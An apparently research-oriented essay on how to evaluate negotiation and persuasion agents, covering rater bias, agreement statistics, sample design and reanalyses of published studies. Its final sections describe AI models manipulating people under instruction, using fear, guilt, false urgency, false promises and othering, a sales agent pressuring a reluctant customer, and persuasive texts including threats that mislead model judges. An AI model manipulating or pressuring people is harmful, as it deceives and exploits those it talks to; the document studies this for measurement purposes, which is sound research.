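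Comparing a rater's two skill scores will probably understate outcome bias. Many of the students in Baron and Hershey's study said they remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them regardless of the outcome. A better test shows different raters different endings to the same dialogue. Rollouts make this easy, because a simulated buyer may accept $17.50 in one continuation and walk away in another.

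In an invented example, Benjamin's reply averages 4.1 among raters who see a sale, 2.7 among those who see the buyer leave, and 3.6 among those who see no ending. The two endings produce scores 1.4 points apart, and most of that gap comes from the bad ending. Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original included a group without an ending, so neither can separate the effect of success from that of failure.

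In the second pass, raters could see the results of several rollouts instead of one ending. For example, they could see that 6 of 20 simulated buyers paid more than $17.30. The simulated buyers have to resemble real ones, or the raters will learn only what works on simulated buyers.

### Absolute scores or paired comparisons

An absolute rating gives each reply its own score. In a paired comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Feng and colleagues used both methods in their study of SAVOIR.

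Raters may be partly comparing replies even when they give absolute scores. In research on people who mark speaking tests, Davis (2014) describes a theory that raters judge a performance against others they can see or remember, rather than by a fixed rule. If so, a rater who has just read five terrible replies may give an average one a 4.

Paired comparisons give every rater the same reference point. They also cancel out differences in severity, since a harsh rater still has to choose one of the two. This helps if training leaves raters further apart in severity, as it did in the study of spoken English.

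But a preference doesn't show whether either reply was good. An agent can win 80% of its comparisons because the other agent is very weak. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 6 for four agents to 45 for ten. The method is fair only when both agents faced the same situation. Two sellers can answer the same $14 offer, but after a few turns their negotiations will differ, and one may have met a more generous buyer.

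Pairing replies doesn't remove raters' preference for visible technique either, and may strengthen it, because "I can do $18" looks bare beside a reply with a compliment, a reason and a deadline. Asking raters "Which reply is more likely to get this seller above $17.30?" should help more than asking which is more strategic.

Paired comparisons of single replies are probably better for comparing a few similar agents. Absolute scores suit whole dialogues and studies that test whether an agent is good enough to use. Researchers with enough money could score everything on an absolute scale, then use paired comparisons to separate agents with similar scores.

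### Order effects

In paired comparisons, raters may favour whichever reply they read first. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders, to different raters. If agent A wins 70% of the time when its reply comes first and 50% when it comes second, its average is 60%, and coming first raises its win rate about 10 points above that average. A study that always put A first would have reported 70%.

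When raters give absolute scores, each rater should get the dialogues in a different random order, with the agents mixed together. Baron and Hershey placed matching cases as far apart as they could and reversed the order for half the students. Each rater should also score a similar share of every agent's dialogues. If one person rates all of agent A's dialogues and another rates all of agent B's, a difference in the raters' severity will look like a difference in the agents' skill.

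Tired raters may become careless or start giving everything a 3. Chebrolu and colleagues checked for this by calculating agreement in overlapping blocks of 50 replies, and found it stable throughout the session on all but one question. But agreement can stay high even if all the raters become more lenient. Showing raters the same few dialogues near the beginning and end of the session would reveal this, at least among those who don't remember their first score.

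### Choosing the dialogues

Researchers should draw the dialogues at random before anyone reads them, because dialogues picked as good examples usually make the agent look better than it is. Every agent should face the same scenarios and partners. The sample should also include talks that ended without a deal, because otherwise an agent that drives away half its buyers will be judged only on the half who stayed.

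The sample also needs enough dialogues for each comparison. Chebrolu and colleagues rated 200 replies from emotional conversations, but these covered nine conditions with 10 to 46 replies each. None of the differences between the conditions with longer conversations was statistically significant. Using only two or three conditions, with 60 or more replies each, would have allowed fewer comparisons but given clearer results.

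If failed talks are so rare that a random sample would contain only a handful, the researcher can include more of them and correct for this in the average. Suppose 10% of an agent's talks fail but half the sample consists of failures, and replies are rated 4.0 on average in successful talks and 3.0 in failed ones. The unweighted average is 3.5. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 3.9, which is the figure to report for the agent as a whole.

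## Measuring how far raters agree

Suppose two raters score the same four replies from 1 to 5. Rater A gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. B always scores one point higher, so they never give the same score but rank the replies identically. A researcher could rely on either rater to find the best reply, but not to decide whether an agent averages at least 3, because A's scores average 2.5 and B's average 3.5. Common agreement statistics give this pair values from −0.28 to 1, because some count only identical scores as agreement while others ignore a constant difference between raters.

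### Statistics that count exact matches

Percent agreement, P_o, is the number of replies on which two raters match, divided by the number of replies. For A and B it is 0. Some matches happen by luck, so kappa statistics subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce, P_e, and rescale the remainder:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

The versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two fixed raters, uses the rate at which they would match if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them at random. A and B both give each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so P_e is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.1875, and kappa is −0.23.

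Fleiss' kappa also works for three or more raters. For a reply scored by m raters, it takes the share of rater pairs that match:

P_i = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (m(m − 1))

Here n_j is the number of raters who gave score j. P_o is the average of P_i over all replies, and P_e is Σ p_j², where p_j is the share of all ratings that went to score j. For A and B, P_e is 0.22 and kappa is −0.28.

Randolph's kappa treats all q possible scores as equally likely, however often raters use each one, so the agreement expected by chance, P_e, is 1/q. With five levels, its value for A and B is −0.25. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, gives the same formula under an older name, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S.

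These statistics suit categories without an order, such as "small talk" and "threat to leave". On a 1–5 scale, they ignore how far apart the raters' scores are. Fleiss' formula, for example, uses only the counts of matching scores. If five raters give one reply 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and another reply 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, six of the ten pairs of scores match in both cases, so P_i is 0.6 for both replies.

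*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 evaluation papers and found five that made the mistake of applying an unweighted kappa to an ordered or three-way scale. Another 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic at all. Feng and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for their expert study, and this statistic is also unweighted. If it covers the 1–5 strategy ratings, it may understate how far the experts agreed.

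### Statistics that count distance

Quadratic-weighted kappa compares two raters by the squared distance between their scores:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij O_ij / Σ w_ij E_ij, with w_ij = (i − j)²

Weighted kappa is 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij, where O_ij is the share of replies to which one rater gave i and the other gave j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A 4–5 split counts 1 and a 1–5 split counts 16. Raters A and B are always one point apart, so their average squared distance is 1. Random pairing of their scores would give an average of 3.5, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71.

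Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced studies. The researcher must choose how to measure the distance between two scores. Nominal alpha records only whether they match, interval alpha uses their squared difference, and ordinal alpha uses the number of ratings that lie between them. For A and B, nominal alpha is −0.12, interval alpha is 0.71 and ordinal alpha is 0.73, so a reported alpha is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version.

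Both *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) and *Measurement Without Validity* recommend a weighted kappa or a suitable alpha for ordered ratings. The two statistics usually have similar values. In *SHOE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate image-recognition software, five people scored items from 0 to 4. The average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.590, and the ordinal alpha was 0.566.

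### Two intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation splits the variation in scores into the parts due to real differences between dialogues (σ²_d), differences in the raters' severity (σ²_r), and everything else, including carelessness (σ²_e).

ICC(2,1) = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_r + σ²_e)

ICC(3,1) = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_e)

ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool and counts differences in severity as error. ICC(3,1) concerns only the raters in the study and ignores constant differences between them. The 1 in both names means the coefficient applies to a single rater's scores.

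Statistical software estimates the parts of the variance from an analysis of variance, which gives a mean square for replies, raters and error. For raters A and B, these are 3.33, 2 and 0. With two raters and four replies, the variance between replies, σ²_d, is (3.33 − 0)/2, or 1.67, and the variance between raters, σ²_r, is (2 − 0)/4, or 0.5. ICC(2,1) is then 1.67/2.17, or 0.77, and ICC(3,1) is 1.

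Researchers sometimes confuse consistency with agreement. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) describes ICC(3,1) as a measure of "absolute consistency", but raters A and B have an ICC(3,1) of 1 even though they never give the same score.

| Statistic | Question it answers | A and B | Suits a 1–5 scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often do raters give the same score? | 0% | Only beside another statistic |
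| Cohen's kappa | Do two raters match more often than their own habits would produce by chance? | −0.23 | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Do several raters match more often than their pooled scores would by chance? | −0.28 | No |
| Randolph's kappa | Do raters match more often than if every score were equally likely? | −0.25 | No |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Are two raters' scores closer together than chance would put them? | 0.71 | Yes |
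| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | The same, for any number of raters | 0.73 | Yes |
| ICC(2,1) | Could one rater's score stand in for another's? | 0.77 | Yes, if the steps are about equal |
| ICC(3,1) | Do these raters separate the replies in the same way? | 1.00 | Yes, if every rater scores every agent |

For a typical strategy study with five raters, ordinal alpha is a safe choice. ICC(2,1) is a useful addition because the calculations below for averages and numbers of raters use it.

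An intraclass correlation also depends on how much the dialogues vary in quality. Suppose σ²_r and σ²_e add up to 0.25. If the variance in the dialogues' true quality, σ²_d, is 0.75, ICC(2,1) is 0.75. If all the dialogues come from good agents and σ²_d is only 0.1, ICC(2,1) falls to 0.29, even though the same raters are just as careful.

Small studies also give imprecise estimates of agreement. With five raters and 14 dialogues, an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.75. James recommends reporting such intervals with every agreement statistic.

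### When one answer is rare

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always match. Suppose two raters read 100 replies and mark whether each one contains a threat to leave. They agree on 92 replies in both of these invented cases:

| | Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Agreement expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats are common | 46 | 46 | 8 | 50% | 0.84 |
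| Threats are rare | 2 | 90 | 8 | 89% | 0.29 |

In the case where threats are rare, each rater finds six (assuming the eight disagreements split evenly). Two people who each marked six replies at random would agree 89% of the time, so even perfect agreement would be only 11 percentage points better than chance. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of measures for medical data, warns that kappa is unstable in unbalanced data like this, even when observed agreement is high.

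The imbalance between yes and no ratings lowers alpha more than having only two options does. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the low alphas for its yes/no ratings to raters having only two options, but that can't be the whole reason, since the raters in the table have two options in both cases.

For very unbalanced data, James suggests Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. It gives 0.91 for the rare threats. But the low kappa reflects real disagreement here, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten replies that at least one of them marked as threats. Researchers studying manipulation are mainly interested in the rare cases, so they should publish the four counts along with whichever statistic they prefer.

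### Averaging several raters

Most studies use the average of several raters, which is more reliable than one rater's score because some of the random errors cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k raters, R, from that of one, r:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater's intraclass correlation is 0.5, the average of five raters has a reliability of 2.5/3, or 0.83. For two, three and ten raters the figures are 0.67, 0.75 and 0.91, so the first few extra raters help most. Solving the formula for k gives the number of raters needed:

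k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

To reach 0.8, a study needs four raters if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.3.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of one rater from that of several combined. Chebrolu and colleagues reported 0.774 for the combined scores of three raters in their practice round, which corresponds to about 0.53 for one rater. If a paper doesn't say whether its intraclass correlation is for one rater or for the average, readers may mistake mediocre agreement for excellent agreement.

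The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging can't remove a bias that the raters share, and such a bias raises r, the correlation between their scores, because they give undeserved points to the same replies.

### How many raters, dialogues and scenarios

A reliable score for each dialogue doesn't guarantee a reliable comparison between agents. Suppose two agents play the same scenarios and the same people rate both. The gap between the agents' scores varies for four reasons:

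- **Scenario:** some situations suit one agent better (variance σ²_s).
- **Dialogue:** another conversation in the same scenario might have gone differently (σ²_c).
- **Rater:** some people like one agent's style more (σ²_p).
- **Everything else:** raters react differently to particular dialogues and make mistakes (σ²_e).

With S scenarios, D dialogues per agent in each scenario, R raters and N ratings per agent, the standard error of the average gap is:

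SE = √(σ²_s/S + σ²_c/(S × D) + σ²_p/R + σ²_e/N)

The invented variances 0.10, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.60 show what this means for a budget of 70 ratings per agent.

| Scenarios | Dialogues per scenario | Raters in the study | Raters per dialogue | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 14 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 35 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 70 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.15 |

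The last design is the best. Each of the five raters scores both agents in 14 scenarios that nobody else rates, so the study covers 70 scenarios without depending on one person's taste. Adding raters to the same few scenarios reduces the standard error much less. If 50 raters all scored the same 14 scenarios, the standard error would still be 0.19, even with 700 ratings per agent.

A study can measure agreement only if two or more raters score the same dialogues. A good compromise is to have all the raters score perhaps a fifth of the dialogues and divide the rest among them.

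The best numbers of scenarios, dialogues and raters depend on the actual variances, which a pilot can estimate. For example, four raters could score two dialogues per agent in each of ten scenarios, and a mixed-effects model could then separate the four sources of variance. If σ²_s is large, the study needs more scenarios. If σ²_c is large but new scenarios are expensive to write, researchers can add dialogues to the existing ones instead. If σ²_p is large, the study needs more raters, and researchers should also examine why some raters favor a particular agent.

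### Correcting for severity

When raters score different dialogues, an agent can do badly because it happened to get the harsh ones. The many-facet Rasch model, which language testers often use, estimates the raters' severity and the quality of the dialogues together. It predicts the odds that a rater will give a score of k instead of k − 1:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

B is the quality of the dialogue, D the difficulty of the dimension, C the severity of the rater and F_k the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. All four are on the same logarithmic scale.

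For example, a dialogue might have B = 1 on a dimension with D = 0, where the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater of average severity (C = 0), the right-hand side is 0.5, so a rater choosing between a 3 and a 4 picks the 4 about 62% of the time. For a harsh rater (C = 1), the right-hand side is −0.5, and the probability falls to about 38%. Under the model, a 4 from the harsh rater is therefore better evidence of quality than a 4 from the average one.

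Subtracting each rater's average from their scores is simpler and often gives similar results. It works less well near the ends of the scale, where a harsh rater can't score below 1 and a lenient one can't score above 5.

Correcting for rater harshness requires several raters to score some of the same dialogues, and these overlaps must connect everyone in the study, at least indirectly. Otherwise, no statistical model can separate the effects of a harsh rater and a weak agent.

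The correction for severity also assumes that a rater is equally severe with every dialogue. Someone who is harsh only on plain replies will look moderately harsh overall, so the correction will give elaborate replies too much credit and plain ones too little. Software for these models can test for such patterns, but only by comparing raters with one another, so it won't reveal a dislike of plain replies that all the raters share.

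### Reading published figures

Wang and colleagues had two people rate each dialogue in their SOTOPIA-π study. For goal completion, they report a pairwise agreement of 0.80 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.60. Goal completion has 11 possible scores, which would give a kappa of 0.78 at that level of agreement. Two categories would give the reported 0.60, because (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 is 0.60, so the researchers probably grouped the scores into low and high before comparing them. If so, two raters who gave a 6 and a 10 could count as agreeing, and 0.80 would be much weaker agreement than it appears.

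They had also discarded and replaced ratings when two people strongly disagreed, for example by more than five points on goal completion. This affected about 20% of the dialogues. If every discarded pair had counted as a disagreement on goal completion, agreement would have been about 64% and kappa 0.28. That is a worst case, since some of those disagreements concerned the other agent in the dialogue or other dimensions.

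For keeping secrets, the same study reports an agreement of 99.5% and a kappa of 0.99. Nearly every agent scored 0, meaning it had revealed nothing, so the raters had little to disagree about. Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for such skewed scores, and Cohen's kappa for the same ratings could have been close to zero.

Huang and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.71 for SI-Bench, based on three raters who could give only 0, 5 or 10. They don't specify which version of alpha they used, and they give one figure for everything the raters scored, from the analysis of a speaker's motives to the final replies. A single figure can hide weak agreement on the replies, the part closest to strategy.

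*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower alpha of 0.19. Crowdworkers read two excerpts from debates on British politics and chose the one in which a given speaker was more persuasive, or called it a tie. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs. The alpha is nominal, so it treats choosing one excerpt as equally different from calling a tie and from choosing the other excerpt.

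The study is still useful despite the low figure, because different groups of raters produced similar rankings. The researchers combined all 9,702 judgements into a ranking of 22 debaters, then made separate rankings from subgroups of raters. Agreement with the overall ranking, measured by ordinal alpha, was 0.99 for left-leaning raters and 0.92 for right-leaning raters. The 0.99 is partly circular, because left-leaning raters supplied about half of the judgements. Right-leaning raters supplied only 14%, so their 0.92 is better evidence that individual disagreements had largely averaged out.

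The agreement figures for SI-Bench, SOTOPIA-π and the debate raters can't be used to rank how well each group agreed, because they are different statistics and the groups did different tasks. Choosing between two persuasive speakers is harder than telling a bad reply from an excellent one.

Different statistics can give very different measures of agreement for the same set of ratings. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the reviewers' scores gave an ordinal alpha of 0.443 and an ICC(3,k) of 0.888. ICC(3,k) is an intraclass correlation that measures the reliability of the panel's average score and ignores consistent differences in how harshly raters score. Averaging alone could explain the gap, since a reliability of 0.443 for one rater becomes 0.888 for the average of ten under the Spearman–Brown formula.

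Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons across studies. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026), crowdworkers rated 467 conversations with recommendation systems on seven aspects. Alpha was 0.61 for whether a response was relevant, but only 0.23 for whether the system tried to interest the user in something new. For the second aspect, raters had to infer what the system was trying to do, as they do when they judge strategic intent.

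Some papers report only how often all raters agreed. In *SocialArena*, three annotators chose among four labels and all agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing. These figures imply that any two annotators agreed 57% of the time, which gives a Randolph's kappa of 0.42. If the annotators had mostly used two of the labels, in equal proportion, chance agreement would have been about 50% and kappa would have been 0.13.

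Verbal labels for agreement usually come from a scale by Landis and Koch, which calls a kappa above 0.41 moderate and one above 0.61 substantial. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that this scale has no special authority for AI evaluation and proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety ratings and 0.80 for deployment decisions. These minimums are also conventions, but tying them to the consequences of an error is sensible.

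### How strong is SAVOIR's result?

Feng and colleagues report p < 0.01 for SAVOIR's lead of 4.06 to 3.41, but they don't say whether the sample they tested was the individual ratings, probably 70 per agent, or the 14 scenarios. The calculations below assume that each of the five experts rated each agent once in every scenario, and that the standard deviations of 0.72 and 0.85 are for individual ratings.

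If all 70 ratings per agent are independent, the standard error of the gap is √((0.72² + 0.85²)/70), or 0.13. The t statistic is then 0.65/0.13, or about 4.9, which is very strong evidence of a difference between the agents.

But five ratings of the same reply aren't independent. If a negotiation happened to go well for SAVOIR's agent, all five experts saw the same good reply. At the extreme, if the experts always gave identical scores, the study would have only 14 observations per agent with the same spread. The standard error would be 0.30 and t would be about 2.2.

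The truth probably lies between the two, and depends on the correlation ρ between different raters' scores for the same agent and scenario. With five raters, t is 4.9/√(1 + 4ρ):

| Correlation between raters | t | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | Below 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.04 |

The reported kappa of 0.52 can't directly replace ρ, because it doesn't account for how far apart the ratings are and may apply to the other comparisons. Still, a correlation near the middle row is plausible.

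These calculations treat the two agents' scores as unrelated, which may be too pessimistic. Both agents faced the same scenarios, so a difficult one would have lowered both scores. Testing the difference between the agents' scores within each scenario would remove that variation. If the scores correlated at 0.5 across scenarios, even the most cautious calculation, with 14 observations, would give a t of 3.1 instead of 2.2.

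However, all three rows describe only these five experts. Five others might have cared less about the tactics named in the scale.

The same check applies to the experts' preferences about fair credit, where SAVOIR's reward model led by 47 judgements to 11. That is very strong evidence of a preference if the judgements are independent. If the raters had all agreed on every scenario, the lead would be only about nine scenarios to two, and a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

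SAVOIR's lead is probably real for these raters and scenarios, but p < 0.01 may overstate the evidence. The 140 individual scores would take up less space than one of the paper's case studies, and publishing them would resolve most of this uncertainty.

### Vague wording or a real difference of opinion?

Low agreement can mean that raters understood the scale differently, or that they understood it in the same way but disagreed about the reply. If they understood the scale differently, the designer should rewrite it. If they disagreed about the reply, rewriting the scale until everyone agrees would probably change what it measures.

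Individual scores give a first indication of why raters disagree. If four raters give Benjamin's $17.50 compromise a 5, 5, 2 and 2, and another four give it a 4, 4, 3 and 3, the average is 3.5 both times. The 4s and 3s could easily come from an unclear boundary between those two levels. The 5s and 2s look like a dispute over compromising early, especially if the same two raters also give low scores to other early compromises.

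Having raters score some replies again after two weeks helps to separate noise from stable disagreement. Raters who contradict their own earlier scores are guessing or careless, or find that the description fits several levels. Disagreement is stable when raters repeat their own scores but differ from each other, though it may still be about the wording if they consistently read a word such as "effective" differently.

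To find out why raters' scores differ, the researcher can ask each rater how they understand the level description and why they gave their score. If one expert judges the tactics in the compromise and another judges the chance that it leads to a sale above $17.30, a clearer rubric would help. If both are judging that chance, but only one expects Donovan to accept, they disagree about how buyers behave.

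It is also useful to ask factual questions separately from questions of judgement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, the author and three language models agreed well on which statistic a paper had used (an alpha of 0.83), but much less on whether and how the paper had misused it (0.54). The first answer was usually printed in the paper, while the second required judgement. If raters disagree about whether the seller lowered his price, some of them have misread the dialogue or the question. If they agree that he lowered it but not about whether that was wise, explaining "lowered" at greater length won't resolve their disagreement.

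The most direct way to test whether a description's wording causes disagreement is to rewrite it and have two fresh groups of raters score the same dialogues, one with the old version and one with the new. Clearly higher agreement with the new version suggests that the old wording was causing disagreement. The researcher should then check that the new version still measures the same skill and not just the number of tactics used.

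Clear instructions don't guarantee that raters will agree. Joko's crowdworkers had to pass a quiz on the definitions before starting, and he excluded those who did badly on hidden test items, but agreement on some aspects stayed low. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional intelligence, three people compared replies within the same conversations. Kappa for their preferences was 0.21 and 0.23 for two pairs of raters and −0.02 for the third pair, the two people who differed most in age, sex and mental health history. Three people are too few to show that these differences caused the disagreement. But the same pair reached 0.38 on another yes/no judgement, so they weren't answering at random.

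When a disagreement between raters is real, the researcher should publish the spread of scores as well as the average, and check whether the agents' ranking changes when each group of raters is counted separately. Some disagreements about strategy, unlike matters of taste, can also be tested. If two experts disagree about whether Donovan will accept $17.50, the researcher can make the offer to a few dozen buyers and count how many accept.

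## Whether visible tactics go with success

Several studies have recorded both the tactics in a text and what the text achieved. Most find a weak or inconsistent link between the two, although they differ in who judged the texts and in what counted as success. If visible tactics usually worked, raters who rewarded them would do little harm. For example, if compliments, deadlines and mentions of rival buyers nearly always raised the price of the item tracker, a rater could rank the sellers correctly by counting them.

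### What happens when an agent uses more tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, tried to sway people about a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of food supplements. About a third of the participants talked to a version that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive anyone. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

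The eight cues included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and "othering" (turning someone against another group). A language model counted the cues only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its labels only on that subject. The instructions raised the share of replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. In the shortest conversations, which had five model replies, that is an increase from about 0.4 to 1.5 replies with cues.

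The researchers used four measures of success: whether participants strengthened an existing belief, switched sides, agreed to an action such as signing a petition, or gave up or staked part of a cash bonus. In the policy domain, both versions of the model did better than the cards on three measures, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four. More than tripling the rate of manipulative cues therefore made no detectable difference in policy, the only domain where the researchers counted the cues.

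The study could still have missed a modest difference. If the participants were split evenly, each version of the model talked to about 1,100 people about policy, and perhaps half of them counted towards each measure of belief. With groups of that size, a true difference of five percentage points would often not be statistically significant.

The other two domains, finance and health, were exceptions. On finance, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's existing beliefs more often than the other version did. On health, it persuaded more people to switch sides than the other version or the cards did. Both results suggest that manipulation can work, but nobody counted the cues in these conversations, so it is hard to say how much they contributed. The other version was also told not to invent misinformation, so some of the advantage could have come from being free to lie.

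Another odd health result is that the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which looked like reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects.

Extra tactics can also make things worse. In one case from Su and colleagues' sales benchmark, an agent tries to sell a fitness tracker to a simulated customer who already has a watch and ends the first conversation by saying he will think about it. The agent comes back with a limited-time discount of 20%. When the customer says he hasn't changed his mind, it tells him that many hesitant buyers ended up very happy. He calls this a bit pushy, the agent replies that stock is limited and the price may rise, and he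 asks it to stop messaging him about the tracker.

A rater who counted tactics could give this follow-up a high score for its discount, social proof (the mention of other happy customers) and scarcity. The benchmark's total fell from 4.74 to 3.80 out of 10. The customer's intention to buy dropped by one class, from a polite deferral to an explicit refusal, which lowers the total by a full point under the published formula. That is slightly more than the actual fall of 0.94, so the other half of the total, a language model's score for selling skill, appears not to have dropped, even though the agent had just driven the customer away.

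Su and colleagues chose the case to explain why second approaches lowered this agent's English scores by 0.34. One conversation can't show which of the three tactics annoyed the customer, who had asked for time, or whether any message would have. No human buyer took part, and GPT-4o tends to tolerate such pressure politely when it plays the same customer.

Simulated people can also overestimate how persuasive a chatbot will be. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which simulated users predicted that personalised chatbots would encourage greener behaviour. Real participants' behaviour did not change significantly compared with that of people who used non-personalised chatbots.

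### Judging which message will persuade

People who run public health campaigns have long chosen messages by asking members of the target audience, or sometimes experts, how convincing each draft is and using the one with the highest rating. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages, comparing their ratings with their measured effects on outcomes such as attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The higher-rated message was more effective in only 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

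The ratings favored the more effective message in about 88 of 151 pairs (58%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 66%. They may contain some information about which message works better, but even at 66%, a campaign that followed them would choose the weaker message about a third of the time.

The review drew three published replies. Joseph Cappella defended ratings of persuasiveness as a reliable and valid measure. Noar, Barker and Yzer stressed how much the studies differed in their measures and designs. Davis and Duke argued that the success of real public health campaigns supports the use of such ratings. Defenders also cite positive correlations between how persuasive people find a message and how much it affects them, which averaged 0.41 in one review. O'Keefe objects that these correlations compare people rather than messages.

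Another defence is that finding a message convincing may be part of what persuades people. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested this with data on fear appeals from two groups of about 200 people each. The results fitted the idea that judging a message effective leads to persuasion better than they fitted the reverse. This supports asking the intended audience to rate messages. It gives less support to strategy ratings because these usually come from onlookers, and an onlooker who admires Benjamin's offer of $17.50 does not make Donovan any more likely to accept it.

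Part of the difficulty is that alternative messages often differ little in their effects. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) combined 1,149 studies of 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. The option that was better on average typically had an advantage of only about 0.10, expressed as a correlation. The advantage also varied so much that the usually weaker option could well do better in the next study, even when they looked only at particular conditions. These figures measure differences between messages, so both messages in a pair could still be highly persuasive.

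Small differences are hard to measure, which makes raters look worse than they are. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. If an experiment tests each message on 50 people, the truly better message will come out ahead about 84% of the time. Raters who matched the experimental winner in 58% of pairs would then have identified the truly better message in about 62%, assuming their mistakes were unrelated to chance results in the experiments. If the true gap were half as large, the better message would come out ahead only 69% of the time, and the raters' real accuracy would be about 71%. Under either assumption, the raters would still be wrong in about 30% of pairs or more.

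Ratings can also exaggerate a real effect. Noels and colleagues separate studies that measure changes in belief or behaviour from those that measure only how persuasive a text seems. In one set of experiments they cover, ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles. People generally found these more persuasive than other messages, but the effects on how much they would pay or donate were smaller and less consistent.

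### Agreement about rhetoric

High agreement on how much rhetoric a text contains is little evidence of whether the rhetoric works. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Language models did all the rating of rhetoric in that study and were the only targets of persuasion. Four people checked a sample of the material, but only for whether the questions and answers were sound and the explanations readable and coherent.

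In the study's benchmark, JUPE, a model looks at an image and judges whether an answer to a question about it is right. The answer comes alone or with a supporting text. Some texts are plain explanations, and others use one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to experts. A persuasive text succeeded if it got a judge to accept a wrong answer. Fourteen models acted as judges, and three models separately rated the amount of persuasive rhetoric in each text from 1 to 5.

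The three raters agreed closely on which techniques used more rhetoric (intraclass correlation 0.94), but across the 41 techniques their ratings did not correlate with the effect on the judges (correlation 0.00). Threats received the highest rating for rhetoric and lowered the rate at which the judges rejected wrong answers by 15.2 percentage points. The technique with the lowest rating, packing the text with information, lowered it by 14.4 points. Plain explanations lowered it by 12.7 points and the persuasive texts by 12.5 on average.

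The agreement figure compares each rater's average for a technique over many texts, so the raters could have disagreed more about any single text. The judges also differed in which techniques they responded to, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.14 to 0.16. The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that averaging 14 judges raises their reliability to about 0.7, so the technique effects are probably not mostly noise, and a correlation of zero is still informative. But with only 41 techniques, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction remains possible.

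Models that judge answers about images are also very different from buyers on Craigslist. The study is better evidence about rating methods than about selling. It shows that raters can agree almost perfectly on the amount of rhetoric even when that amount does not predict the rhetoric's effect.

### Which tactics go with better results

A count of all tactics can hide which ones go with success. In DeepMind's policy conversations, people changed their beliefs and behaviour less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, but changed their beliefs more when it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. A rater who gave one point for each tactic would have scored all four the same.

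These correlations do not show that fear appeals put people off, because the model may have used fear appeals when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also tested many combinations of cues and outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance. An experiment that randomized when the model was instructed to use each cue would give a clearer answer.

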